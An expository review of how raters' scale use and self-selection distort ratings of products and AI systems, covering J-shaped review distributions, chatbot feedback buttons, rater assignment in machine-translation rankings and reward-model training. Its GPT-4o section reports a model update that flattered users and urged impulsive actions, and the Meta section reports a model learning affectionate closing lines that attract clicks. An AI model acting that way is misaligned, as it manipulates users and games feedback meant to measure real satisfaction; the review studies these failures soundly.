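The two groups gave the empathic systems similar ratings, but the Chinese participants rated the other two systems much higher, with median differences of up to 52 points on emotional responsiveness. Schmidmaier and colleagues point out that if translation had a uniform effect, it should have shifted the ratings of all four systems. They suggest response style as one explanation, because earlier research found that Chinese respondents avoid strong rejection more than British respondents do, while both groups avoid strong agreement about equally. All ten statements are favourable to the system, so a reluctance to use the low end of the scale would raise all ten ratings together, and the invariance tests might not detect it.

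A 52-point gap seems too large to come from response style alone, given the modest differences in the student survey. It could also come from a cultural difference in how people judge a lack of empathy, or from the fact that different companies recruited the two groups. The researchers did not measure scale use separately, so they could not distinguish among the three explanations.

Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) calculated measures of scale use in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*. In their study, 361 people in Japan, Argentina and Italy listened to music that an AI model had generated from the prompts "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty". Each person gave 36 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well words such as "sweet", "happy" and "cold" fitted the clips.

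| Country | Average rating | Share of 1s and 5s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 2.69 | 26% |
| Argentina | 1.98 | 48% |
| Italy | 1.97 | 47% |

Spanio and colleagues use the average rating as a measure of acquiescence, and Japan ranks highest on it. In Harzing's survey, Japan had the lowest acquiescence of 26 countries. Midpoint responding could explain both results, because a preference for the middle of the scale raises the average when most ratings are low.

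The share of endpoint ratings is also ambiguous here, because some of the difference could come from what people heard rather than how they use the scale. With an average of only 1.98, at least three quarters of the Argentine endpoint ratings must have been 1s, and a listener who hears no anger in a clip has good reason to rate its anger 1.

The overall difference between the countries disappeared after z-score standardization. Standardization sets every listener's average to zero, so the difference would have disappeared even if Japanese listeners really had heard more of these qualities in the music. The result therefore doesn't support Spanio and colleagues' conclusion that most of the difference came from scale use.

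The differences that remained after standardization are more informative. Italian listeners tended to call rough-sounding clips sour, while Argentine listeners tended to call them bitter. A general habit of giving high, low or extreme ratings can't explain that, but differences in what the words mean in each language might.

Many comparisons of AI output don't test whether raters in different countries use the scale differently. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) ranks ten countries by how well AI-generated images depicted their cultures, using scores from three raters in each country. With so few raters, some countries could rank high or low because their raters were lenient or severe. The researchers also recruited through colleges in five of the countries and through an online platform in the other five, which makes the countries harder to compare.

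### The respondent who always picks the middle

Response style can also distort comparisons in which people rate no AI output. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten language models with those of 50,116 people from 30 countries in the European Social Survey. For each question, they calculated the alignment between a person and a model as

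$$A = 1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{model's answer}|}{\text{number of answer options}}$$

and then averaged over the questions. A higher score is supposed to mean that the model's stated values are closer to the person's.

As a check, Wightman and colleagues added an imaginary respondent who always picks the exact middle of the scale. This respondent has no opinions, yet its alignment was higher with some social groups than with others. The formula makes this unavoidable, because the respondent's alignment with a person depends only on how far that person's answer is from the midpoint. The scores on a five-point scale are as follows, with a respondent who picks each answer with equal probability for comparison.

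| Person's answer | Alignment with the midpoint respondent | Average alignment with the random respondent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Two people who take the same side on every question would get different scores if one always answered mildly and the other strongly. If a group moved 10% of its answers from 2 or 4 to the nearest endpoint, its alignment with the midpoint respondent would fall by 0.02, twice the gap of about 0.01 the study found between men and women across the real models. The score would be equally misleading if the group's answers reflected stronger convictions rather than response style, because the midpoint respondent doesn't share any group's convictions.

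Real models do take sides, and Wightman and colleagues conclude that extreme responding does not explain their main results. They think it could account for part of the pattern, though, especially for models that favour the middle. They name Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as examples in the main text, but the appendix lists Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7. Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large also had the highest overall alignment, at 0.745 and 0.708. These two models may really be closer to European opinion, but middling answers would also raise their scores, because the midpoint is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer.

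### From country to rater

National averages say little about how an individual will use a rating scale. If the counts in the student survey roughly follow bell curves, their means and standard deviations suggest that a randomly chosen Japanese student has about a 72% chance of using the midpoint more than a randomly chosen US student. The US student has only about a 56% chance of using the endpoints more, which is close to even.

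Across all four groups, country accounts for about 10% of the variation in how often students choose the midpoint and 2% of the variation in how often they choose the endpoints. Knowing a student's country would therefore reduce the typical error in guessing their midpoint use by about 5% and their endpoint use by about 1%. Demographics also explain little of how raters use the scale in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from many countries.

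A correction based on nationality would therefore misadjust the scores of many individual raters. It would stretch the scores of every Japanese rater, including those who already favour the endpoints. It would also ignore differences within countries. In Harzing's survey, Malaysians of Chinese descent had significantly different response styles from Malays. *CulturalFrames* (2025) collected ratings of AI-generated images in ten countries, and the youngest raters gave the highest average scores in five of them, though this could reflect either leniency or taste.

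Nationality is more useful for assigning raters to systems. If every system gets the same mix of countries, national differences in how high or low raters score overall cancel out, just as individual differences do when the same people score every system. A country whose raters spread their scores widely will still have more influence on the result.

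## Why do volunteered ratings pile up at the ends of the scale?

Researchers can give every AI system the same mix of raters only if they choose the raters themselves. On shopping sites, and with the thumbs buttons in chat products, users decide whether to rate. Star ratings collected this way are often J-shaped, with many ratings at the top of the scale, some at the bottom and few in between.

For *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) collected more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. In each category, 72% to 78% of reviews gave four or five stars. Among products with at least 20 reviews, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution of ratings for 90%. Even when a product averaged about three stars, its ratings nearly always had more than one peak, so an average of three rarely meant that reviewers agreed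 the product was mediocre.

### Who buys and who posts

Hu and colleagues attribute the J shape to people's choices about whether to buy a product and whether to review it. People who expect to like a product are more likely to buy it, which leaves few critics among the potential reviewers. Buyers with strong opinions are more likely to post a review than buyers with moderate ones.

Their model describes a customer's satisfaction as u = q + v, where q is the product's quality and v is personal taste, which follows a bell curve around zero. The customer buys if u exceeds the price, and posts only if u is below a lower cutoff or above an upper one. Suppose that quality is 0, tastes have a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoffs are −1 and 1. If everyone bought the product, complaints and praise would balance and the average satisfaction in the posts would be 0, even though nobody with a moderate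 opinion had posted. If only people whose satisfaction was above −1.5 bought it, the average would rise to 0.52. The model assumes, for simplicity, that customers know before they buy how satisfied they will be, so it has no disappointed buyers.

The effect of buying on ratings probably varies between products. In a separate model, *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications* (Chen, Li and Talluri, 2019) found that buying inflates ratings most for niche products.

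Hu and colleagues also tested two rival explanations, that customers might really have polarized tastes or that reviewers might exaggerate. They asked 66 students to listen to a randomly chosen music CD, "Mr. A-Z", and review it on a website that resembled Amazon's, and 60 did.

| | Students | Amazon reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 3.12 | 3.54 |
| Share of 5s | 3% | almost half |
| Share of 1s | 7% | 17% |
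| Share of 2s, 3s and 4s | about 90% | under 40% |

The students' ratings had a single peak, while Amazon's ratings of the same CD were J-shaped. The six students who didn't reply cannot account for the gap between the means, because even if all six had given the CD a 5, the students' mean would have been only 3.29. Students who felt more passionate about their review were more willing to post it on Amazon, with a correlation of 0.62.

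The experiment used one CD, which the students hadn't bought. It removed self-selection in both buying and posting, so it can't show how much each contributed. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher Amazon mean to who buys, but who posts can also raise the mean. The students were also presumably writing for researchers rather than other shoppers, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people exaggerate for a public audience.

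### How posting rates change an average

Suppose that 1,000 people use a product, and that how often they post a rating depends on their opinion of it.

| Opinion | Users | Posting rate | Posts | Share of users | Share of posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 star | 50 | 20% | 10 | 5% | 11% |
| 2 stars | 150 | 4% | 6 | 15% | 7% |
| 3 stars | 300 | 2% | 6 | 30% | 7% |
| 4 stars | 350 | 6% | 21 | 35% | 24% |
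| 5 stars | 150 | 30% | 45 | 15% | 51% |

The average opinion is 3.40, but the 88 posts average 3.97, even though nobody exaggerated. Ten times as many users would produce about 880 posts with the same average.

The average rises in this example because delighted users outnumber furious ones and are also more likely to post. It would instead fall to 2.81 if 60% of furious users and 10% of delighted ones posted.

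Extreme responding can produce a similar chart, but it changes the scores people give rather than which people give them. A researcher can tell it apart from self-selection by getting everyone to rate, as Hu and colleagues did with the CD. If moderate ratings were missing because of self-selection, they will then appear, but extreme responders will still choose the endpoints.

### Twenty-five platforms

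Studies of reviews use Amazon data unusually often, and its J shape might not be typical of other platforms. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2018) compared over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. It measured polarity as the share of ratings in the top and bottom fifths of the scale (the 1s and 5s on a five-star scale). If every score were equally common, polarity would be 40%. More than two-thirds of the platforms exceeded that, including Amazon, Airbnb and Google's restaurant reviews. MovieLens, Netflix and the beer site RateBeer were below 30%. Nearly all the platforms had more positive ratings than negative ones.

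Polarity was lower on platforms where the typical reviewer had posted many reviews, probably because frequent reviewers are less selective about what they rate. The number of reviews per reviewer explained 39% of the variation in polarity between platforms. The same pattern appeared within Yelp. When frequent and infrequent reviewers rated the same restaurants, 36% of the frequent reviewers' ratings were 1s or 5s, compared with 57% of the infrequent reviewers'.

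Response style might explain the Yelp result even though differences between restaurants can't, since people who favour the endpoints may also review less often. Schoenmueller and her co-authors ran two experiments that help to rule this out. They randomly divided 149 students into two groups for restaurant reviews and another 158 for book reviews. In each experiment, one group had to review the last restaurant they had visited or the last book they had read. The other reviewed one they had reviewed before or would be most likely to review. Ratings of the last experience peaked at 4, while ratings of the chosen experience piled up at the ends. Random assignment should have given both groups a similar mix of response styles, so the difference most likely came from the choice of what to review.

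Selective posting also makes averages less informative. For 39 popular songs, the average Amazon rating explained 0.4% of the variation in Amazon sales rank. When researchers asked 146 online workers to rate the songs they knew from a fixed list, the average of those ratings explained 17%. Sales measure popularity rather than quality, and 39 songs is a small sample.

A comparison with film critics also suggests that selective posting affects ratings. For 150 films, critics' scores had a correlation of 0.79 with audience ratings on IMDb and 0.37 with those on Amazon. Reviewers had posted an average of 367 reviews each on IMDb, compared with four on Amazon. The two sites differ in many other ways, so selective posting may not explain the whole difference.

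### When silent customers answer

The best evidence on silent customers comes from a hotel group that already had their private opinions. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, studied 389,789 guests who had scored their stay from 1 to 10 in a private survey. The hotel group invited a random quarter of them to post a public review as well. Karaman's estimates imply the following chances of posting:

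| Private score | Without an invitation | With an invitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without an invitation, the angriest guests were more than six times as likely to post as guests who gave a 7, but with one they were only 1.6 times as likely. Guests responded to the invitation at an unusually high rate, perhaps because they had just agreed to fill in a survey.

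Karaman used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to compare the reviewers' private scores with those of all surveyed guests. The invitation reduced the divergence from 0.078 to 0.016 but did not correct the average. In a simulation of a typical hotel, the private scores averaged 4.41 on a five-star scale, while the public ratings averaged 4.49 without invitations and 4.51 with them. The public average stayed too high because delighted guests were numerous and still posted more often than the average guest.

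These data also help show whether reviewers exaggerate, because Karaman could compare each reviewer's private and public scores. Uninvited reviewers saw the hotel's existing average beside the review form and tended to move towards it. Among those who had privately given a 2 out of 10, about 40% publicly gave more than one star. Only 4% of the invited reviewers, whose form did not show the average, did so. Posting in public therefore made ratings less extreme, at least for hotels.

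One weakness is that only about 2% of guests answered the private survey, so even Karaman's "silent" customers, who didn't review publicly, had already volunteered an opinion once.

Payment can also bring in opinions that voluntary reviews miss. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, analysed an experiment in which Airbnb offered some guests a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews. The additional reviews tended to be more negative than those in the control group. Guests who reviewed only because of the coupon were apparently less satisfied than those who reviewed without one. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* reports an experiment in which voluntary reviews of employers had a different distribution from compulsory ones. Either a relatively high payment or an appeal to help others reduced the difference. However, payment may also make people write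 more positively than they otherwise would.

In *Online Reviews*, a review of the field, Bondi and Rossi (2026) conclude that many distortions are hard to correct without creating new trade-offs. For example, the hotel group's invitations improved the sample of reviews on its own site but also changed the sample on TripAdvisor. In a separate trial at a random subset of hotels, the invitations reduced one-star reviews on TripAdvisor by an estimated 48%, apparently because angry guests had already complained on the hotel's own site.

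### Thumbs, hearts and complaints

Chatbot users rarely click the feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in about 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attributed this to the developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that about 0.1% of messages received one.

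The hearts also clustered in conversations where users bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. Users often added one to end a chat warmly. A dry but correct answer about tax may please its reader just as much without getting a heart. There is much less public evidence about which users click.

Thumbs buttons also have no middle option. A user with a moderate opinion must either stay silent or overstate it, so moderate opinions would not appear in the data even if every user clicked.

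Typed feedback, by contrast, is mostly negative. *WildReward* (2026) includes an analysis of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out a mistake, and only 1% contained positive feedback. In the Google logs, about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. Nam and colleagues suggest that users complain because they need a better answer, while praise gets them nothing further. A developer who counted hearts could therefore judge the same chatbot much more favorably than one who counted complaints.

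Nam and colleagues propose using software to detect sentiment in typed messages. This gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons did. The larger sample is still self-selected, because users choose when to voice their frustration.

Developers must also decide how to treat responses that users don't rate. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict heart reactions and treated every message without one as a negative example. This counted a user who loved an answer but didn't click the heart the same as one who hated it. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, since users rarely react warmly to a refusal.

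Hearts carry some information about satisfaction. A ten-percentage-point higher share of messages with hearts on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But the number of hearts depends on how many users love an answer and how many of them click. In a live test, the chatbot that Han and colleagues trained most strongly on the reward model received 28% more hearts than the baseline. They also found that too much of this training could lead a model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Such lines can prompt satisfied users to click without improving the answer, so some of the 28% increase may reflect more clicking rather than more satisfaction.

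### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data among the changes in the update. The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed, so it's unclear from this account how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

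OpenAI also used thumbs ratings to test its models before release. It tried each new version on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. Because the test relied partly on thumbs ratings, it was poorly suited to catching a problem that those ratings had helped to cause. The users who tried this update seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead because of these results, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

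It is unclear how much self-selection mattered here. The people who clicked were volunteers, but if most users enjoy agreement in the moment, a random sample of users would have favoured the update too. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Asking users a week later might do more to fix that than asking a wider range of users.

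### Recovering the missing opinions

The most direct remedy is to ask a random sample of users and persuade as many of them as possible to answer. In the example of 1,000 users, 100 random answers would usually give an average within about 0.2 points of the true 3.40. The volunteers' average would still be 0.57 points too high no matter how many posted.

The response rate determines how much the silent users could still change the result. If a share r of the sample answers on a five-point scale with a mean of m, the true mean lies somewhere between

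$$r m + (1 - r) \times 1 \quad \text{and} \quad r m + (1 - r) \times 5$$

This range is 4(1 − r) points wide, where r is the response rate. That is 0.36 points for the 91% response in the CD experiment, 1.6 points for a 60% response (close to the highest rates in the hotel study), and 3.6 points for the 8.8% who posted in the example. These are worst cases, but they show why a developer may learn more by following up persistently with a few hundred users than by showing a pop-up to everyone.

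The alternative is to weight each rating by the estimated chance that its author would give one. Karaman provides the formula behind this:

$$\text{share of posts} = \text{share of users} \times \frac{\text{posting rate for that opinion}}{\text{average posting rate}}$$

To correct the distortion, an analyst divides the number of posts at each score by the posting rate for that score. In the example, each 5-star post then stands for 3.3 users and each 3-star post for 50, and the average returns to exactly 3.40. This average is less precise than one from a random sample of the same size, because six 3-star posts now represent 300 users. By a standard rule of thumb, the 88 weighted posts give only as much precision as about 40 randomly sampled ratings.

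The posting rates are harder to find, because they can't be calculated from the posts alone. The same 88 posts could have come from 1,000 users who posted at a rate of 8.8% whatever their opinion, in which case about 511 of them held 5-star opinions. Analysts can estimate rates from characteristics such as language or topic, but this corrects the average only if users with the same characteristics are equally likely to post whatever they think. The J shape is a sign that they often aren't.

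Asking a random sample of users for ratings can provide the response rates needed for weighting, but it also gives the average rating directly. The weights are then mainly useful for later ratings, or for groups too small to sample well. They stop working if the response rates change, as they might when a chatbot starts ending its answers with an affectionate goodbye.

An easier approach, which Columbia Business School recommends in its summary of the 25-platform study, is to give more weight to ratings from people who review often. This should reduce the effect of selective posting, but frequent raters may want different things than other users do, and may use a chatbot for different tasks.

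Calibrating raters by adjusting each person's scores for severity and stretch cannot solve the problem. All 88 people who posted in the example already used the scale the same way, so perfect calibration would leave their average at 3.97. The 294 silent users with a 3-star opinion have no scores to adjust. Calibration could even make accurate scores wrong. Someone who rates only the answers they love will give only top scores, and a method that treats a high personal average as leniency would lower them.

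## When do rater differences change which AI system ranks first?

A developer who recruits and pays raters avoids most self-selection but then has to decide which rater scores which outputs, and a poor assignment can make the wrong system rank first.

### Severity and uneven assignment

Suppose two systems both deserve 70 points out of 100. A lenient rater adds 10 points to every score and a harsh rater subtracts 10. The lenient rater scores most of system A's outputs, and the harsh rater scores most of system B's.

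| System | Share scored by the lenient rater (80 points each) | Share scored by the harsh rater (60 points each) | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 20% | 76 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 64 |

A's false lead is the difference between the lenient rater's shares of the two systems' ratings, multiplied by the difference between the raters' scores, or 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. B would have to be more than 12 points better than A to rank first. If each rater scored both systems equally often, both means would be 70. Even with the uneven split, an analyst could spot the problem by comparing each rater's scores for the two systems, since the lenient rater gives both 80 and the harsh rater gives both 60.

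Nobody would plan such a split, but smaller imbalances arise by chance. If each system has 100 outputs and a coin toss decides who scores each one, the false lead has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If a coin toss assigns batches of ten instead, the standard deviation is 4.5 points.

Severity differs even among professionals. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in translations from a 2020 competition. Each error added to a translation's score, so lower scores were better. Six translators worked on each language pair, and they had similar workloads and the same mix of systems. For Chinese to English, the translators' average scores ranged from 3.50 to 6.27, while the eight machine systems' averages ranged only from 5.03 to 5.85. Suppose only the most lenient and the most severe translator had done the scoring.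 If the lenient one's share of the worst system's translations had been 30 percentage points larger than their share of the best system's, that could have hidden the whole gap between the two systems. The translators scored different documents, so harder texts may explain some of the differences in their averages, but each scored about 10,000 segments (roughly, sentences).

The official ranking in that competition, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), came from less evenly assigned ratings. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) traced this to rating tasks built from whole documents, which were too long for one task to include every system. In the 2019 English-Lithuanian evaluation, each system appeared in 38 to 51 tasks but shared only 17 to 31 of them with any one competitor. WMT used z-scores to remove differences in severity, but a z-score also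 depends on what else the rater scored, so a system could gain from sharing tasks with weak competitors.

To test this, Knowles removed the human translations that raters had scored alongside the machine translations and recalculated the rankings. In 12 of 25 rankings based on whole documents, this changed which systems differed significantly. The same happened in only 1 of 21 rankings based on separate sentences, where nearly every task included every system.

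One doubtful result was the 2020 Chinese-English ranking, where a system called VolcTrans had a significant lead over all the others. That lead disappeared when Knowles artificially lowered the scores of the human translations, although VolcTrans's raw scores had not changed. Freitag and colleagues list raw averages that put DeepMind's system first and VolcTrans fifth, half a point behind. VolcTrans may still have been the best machine, because the professional translators also ranked it above the other machines.

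A rater's severity does not change the ranking when it affects every system equally. When *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, replaced the automatic judge that scored all the agents, the scores moved by 13 to 17 points but the ranking stayed the same.

### Stretch and disagreement

Having every rater score every system does not remove the effect of unequal stretch. Suppose four raters score systems X and Y.

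| Rater | X | Y | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60 | 70 | Y by 10 |
| Second | 60 | 70 | Y by 10 |
| Third | 60 | 70 | Y by 10 |
| Fourth | 90 | 50 | X by 40 |
| Mean | 67.5 | 65 | X by 2.5 |

X has the higher mean score, although three of the four raters prefer Y. The fourth rater's 40-point preference for X counts four times as much as each of the others' 10-point preferences for Y. If both gaps reflect the same difference in quality, putting all four raters on the same scale would give Y a 5-point lead. But the fourth rater may have noticed a dangerous mistake in Y that the others missed, in which case X may deserve to win. We can't tell from these eight scores which explanation is right.

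Differences in stretch between raters don't change which system ranks first if the raters agree about quality and all score the same outputs. In the linear model, the gap between a rater's scores for two systems is that rater's stretch times the difference in quality. Every rater therefore scores the better system higher, so it also has the higher average.

Even when raters agree on which answers are better, differences in stretch can change which system ranks first if raters specialise. Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit on coding questions, B is better than A by 1.2 units on writing questions, and there are equally many of each. A rater with a stretch of 2 scores all the coding answers, and one with a stretch of 1 scores all the writing answers. A then scores 2 points higher than B on each coding question and 1.2 points lower on each writing question. A therefore ranks first, although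 B is better overall and each rater scored both systems equally often. Giving both raters the same mix of coding and writing questions would put B first.

### Simulating the same study many times

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested which ways of assigning work to raters produce the same ranking when a study is repeated. They had professional translators rate translated segments and collected nearly 140,000 ratings. The translations came from 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, including human translators, in the 2022 WMT competition. Newer models have since overtaken the machine systems, but the results about raters don't depend on how good those systems were.

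The study used 181 source documents. For each document, three translators from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese evaluated every system's translation. They marked each error as major or minor, and a fixed formula turned the errors into scores.

Because every translation had three ratings, Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies by choosing different ratings from the same data. They typically simulated 250 studies for each design and measured how well the rankings held up:

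$$\text{stable ranking probability} = \frac{\text{ordered pairs of studies that pass}}{\text{all ordered pairs of studies}}$$

A pair of studies passes if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because ordinary rank correlations mostly reflected systems so far apart that almost any study would separate them.

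The measure can miss problems. A study passes automatically if it finds no significant differences, and a bias that all the translators share would not lower the result.

Stability improved most when one translator rated all the systems' versions of a document. Compared with unrestricted assignment, this roughly doubled stability for English-German and also raised it greatly for English-Chinese. A weaker rule, which gave each translator the same number of outputs from every system but allowed them to come from different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. It cancels out a translator's overall severity, but one system can still get the harder documents or the texts on which a translator is unusually strict.

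English-German rankings were most stable when every translator scored an equal share of the documents, but English-Chinese rankings were most stable when the shares were very unequal. The English-Chinese translators often disagreed about single documents but reached similar overall rankings. Riley and colleagues think unequal shares made these rankings more stable because one translator scored enough documents for the disagreements to average out. They still recommend equal shares, with clear guidelines and training to reduce such disagreements.

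Z-scores gave the most stable rankings of the four treatments tested, one of which was leaving the scores unchanged. They helped most when outputs were poorly assigned to raters. Without any grouping of outputs, z-scores raised stability considerably, and for English-Chinese they could make up for the missing grouping. With the recommended design, the gain was modest for English-Chinese and quite small for large English-German studies, because grouping had already cancelled most of the effect of rater severity. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly.

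This advice may not fully apply to ordinary chatbot ratings. The translators were experts who marked errors and never chose an overall score. Untrained raters who choose a number from 1 to 5 can probably differ more in severity and stretch. Careful assignment could therefore matter more for them, but the study did not test that.

### More items or more raters?

With a fixed budget, Riley and colleagues found that one rating for each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of n/2 documents. A simple model shows why. Suppose N items each receive K ratings of both systems, and the same rater scores both systems' outputs for an item. The uncertainty in the average difference between the systems is then

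$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{items}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{NK} = \frac{K\sigma_{\text{items}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{NK}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{items}}$ is how much the true difference between the systems varies from item to item, and $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the random error in one rater's comparison. If the budget NK is fixed, a larger K always increases the variance. When the two sources of variation are equal, going from one rating per item to two increases the variance by half.

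Later work limits this advice to studies that compare averages. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models on labelling tasks, such as judging whether a comment is offensive, with 1 to 500 ratings per item. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough to tell the models apart reliably on at least one measure of performance. The smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than ten ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile.

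The best number of raters per item depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two members of the *Forest vs Tree* team, recommends more items for testing whether a model matches the majority and more raters per item for testing whether it reflects the range of opinion. One rating per item can't show that 40% of people find a comment offensive. For ranking chatbots by average score, the translation results still seem the better guide.

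### Balanced studies with different winners

Even in a well-balanced study, a different system can rank first if other people do the rating. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had two new groups rate English-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. One group, in-house evaluators with strong English, followed nearly the same procedure as WMT's original raters. The other, professional translators, used a more detailed form. In both groups, each rater saw all eight translations of a segment.

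| Raters | Median time per translation | First by overall score | First by marked errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMT's original raters | 34 seconds | Dubformer | Human translation |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | Dubformer | Claude 3.5 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | Human translation | Dubformer |

Some of these leads were tiny. For example, the human translation beat Dubformer, a machine-translation system, by 83.94 to 83.87 on the professionals' overall scores. But the groups also differed in how many errors they marked per segment, averaging 0.65 for the original raters, 3.34 for the in-house evaluators and 4.66 for the professionals. The professionals rated Dubformer highest for accuracy and the human translation highest for fluency, so which ranked first also depended on how much weight each quality received.

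More ratings from the same group made little difference to the rankings. When Popov and colleagues had in-house evaluators rate everything three times, the same systems stayed first on both measures, and only a few adjacent systems lower in the rankings swapped places.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) tested how rankings change when researchers use only some of the raters. It used human judgments from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, in which 65 raters compared six models and two raters agreed only 53% of the time on average. Of the three ranking methods tested, majority voting was the least stable. The most stable method estimated each rater's typical errors and gave partial credit to answers that divided the raters. On two other datasets, all three methods gave the same ranking. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute this to higher agreement among the raters, but each of those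 datasets compared only two systems, so the rankings had fewer ways to change.

Rater differences matter less when systems are far apart. In Bonagiri and colleagues' simulations, every method's ranking accuracy stayed above 98.8%, even when up to 40% of raters deliberately gave bad answers.

### Why agreement statistics miss the problem

Agreement between raters, which researchers often report as evidence that a ranking is reliable, doesn't measure who scored which system. Suppose the lenient and harsh raters from the first example score the same set of outputs, which vary in quality. Their scores are always 20 points apart, so they correlate perfectly but never match. This would be true whether the rest of the work was split evenly or 80/20, but only the 80/20 split gives A its false lead of 12 points.

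Agreement statistics can also look poor merely because most scores are high. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two raters pass or fail each answer and agree on 90% of them.

| Share of answers each rater passes | Both pass | Both fail | Chance agreement | Kappa |
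| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 85% | 5% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 90% | 0% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Kappa falls from 0.80 to below zero even though the raters agree just as often. The low values still matter, because the raters in the last row never agree on which answers fail. But as AI systems improve and most answers pass, kappa can fall even if the raters work as carefully as before.

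A ranking can also be dependable when agreement on single answers is poor, because individual errors partly average out. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared the verdicts of an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, with human votes. Agreement on individual verdicts was low (kappa = 0.20), but the two rankings of nine systems correlated at 0.78.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) also found stable rankings despite low agreement, this time among human raters. Professional translators rated ten pairs of similarly good systems in three formats, and, as advised, the same people rated every system's version of a document. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was only 0.22 to 0.36. Yet the same system won in all three formats for nine of the ten pairs. For the tenth, one format gave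 a different result, but the difference between the systems in that format was not significant.

Which group of translators agrees more can depend on how many documents their rankings cover. Riley and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of translators using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. English-German translators agreed more than English-Chinese translators on single documents (an average of 0.40 against 0.29), but less when rankings were based on all the documents that two translators shared (0.69 against 0.85).

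## How does uneven scale use reach a reward model, and do comparisons keep it out?

Developers train reward models on three kinds of human data: scores, pairs made from scores, and direct choices between two answers. Differences in how harshly raters score and how widely they spread their scores can distort a reward model most when it learns to predict scores. These differences don't change which of two answers a single rater ranks higher, which is a good reason to train on comparisons. But several common ways of handling the data reintroduce their effects.

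### Predicting the scores

*HelpSteer2-Preference* describes reward models trained to predict a rater's score for an answer by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. For answers the model cannot distinguish, the prediction that minimises this error is their average score, which depends on who rated them as well as on how good they were.

Suppose Ada has an offset of 5, Ben has an offset of 3, and all the answers are of average quality. Ada scores 80% of the answers with bullet points and 20% of the plain ones, and Ben scores the rest. Answers with bullet points then average 4.6 and plain ones 3.4. The reward model learns that bullet points add 1.2 to a score, and any model trained on its scores will learn to use them. Assigning answers to raters at random would prevent this, but the reward model would still learn the scale of an average rater, who, as *PEBS*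 (2026) points out, may not match any individual.

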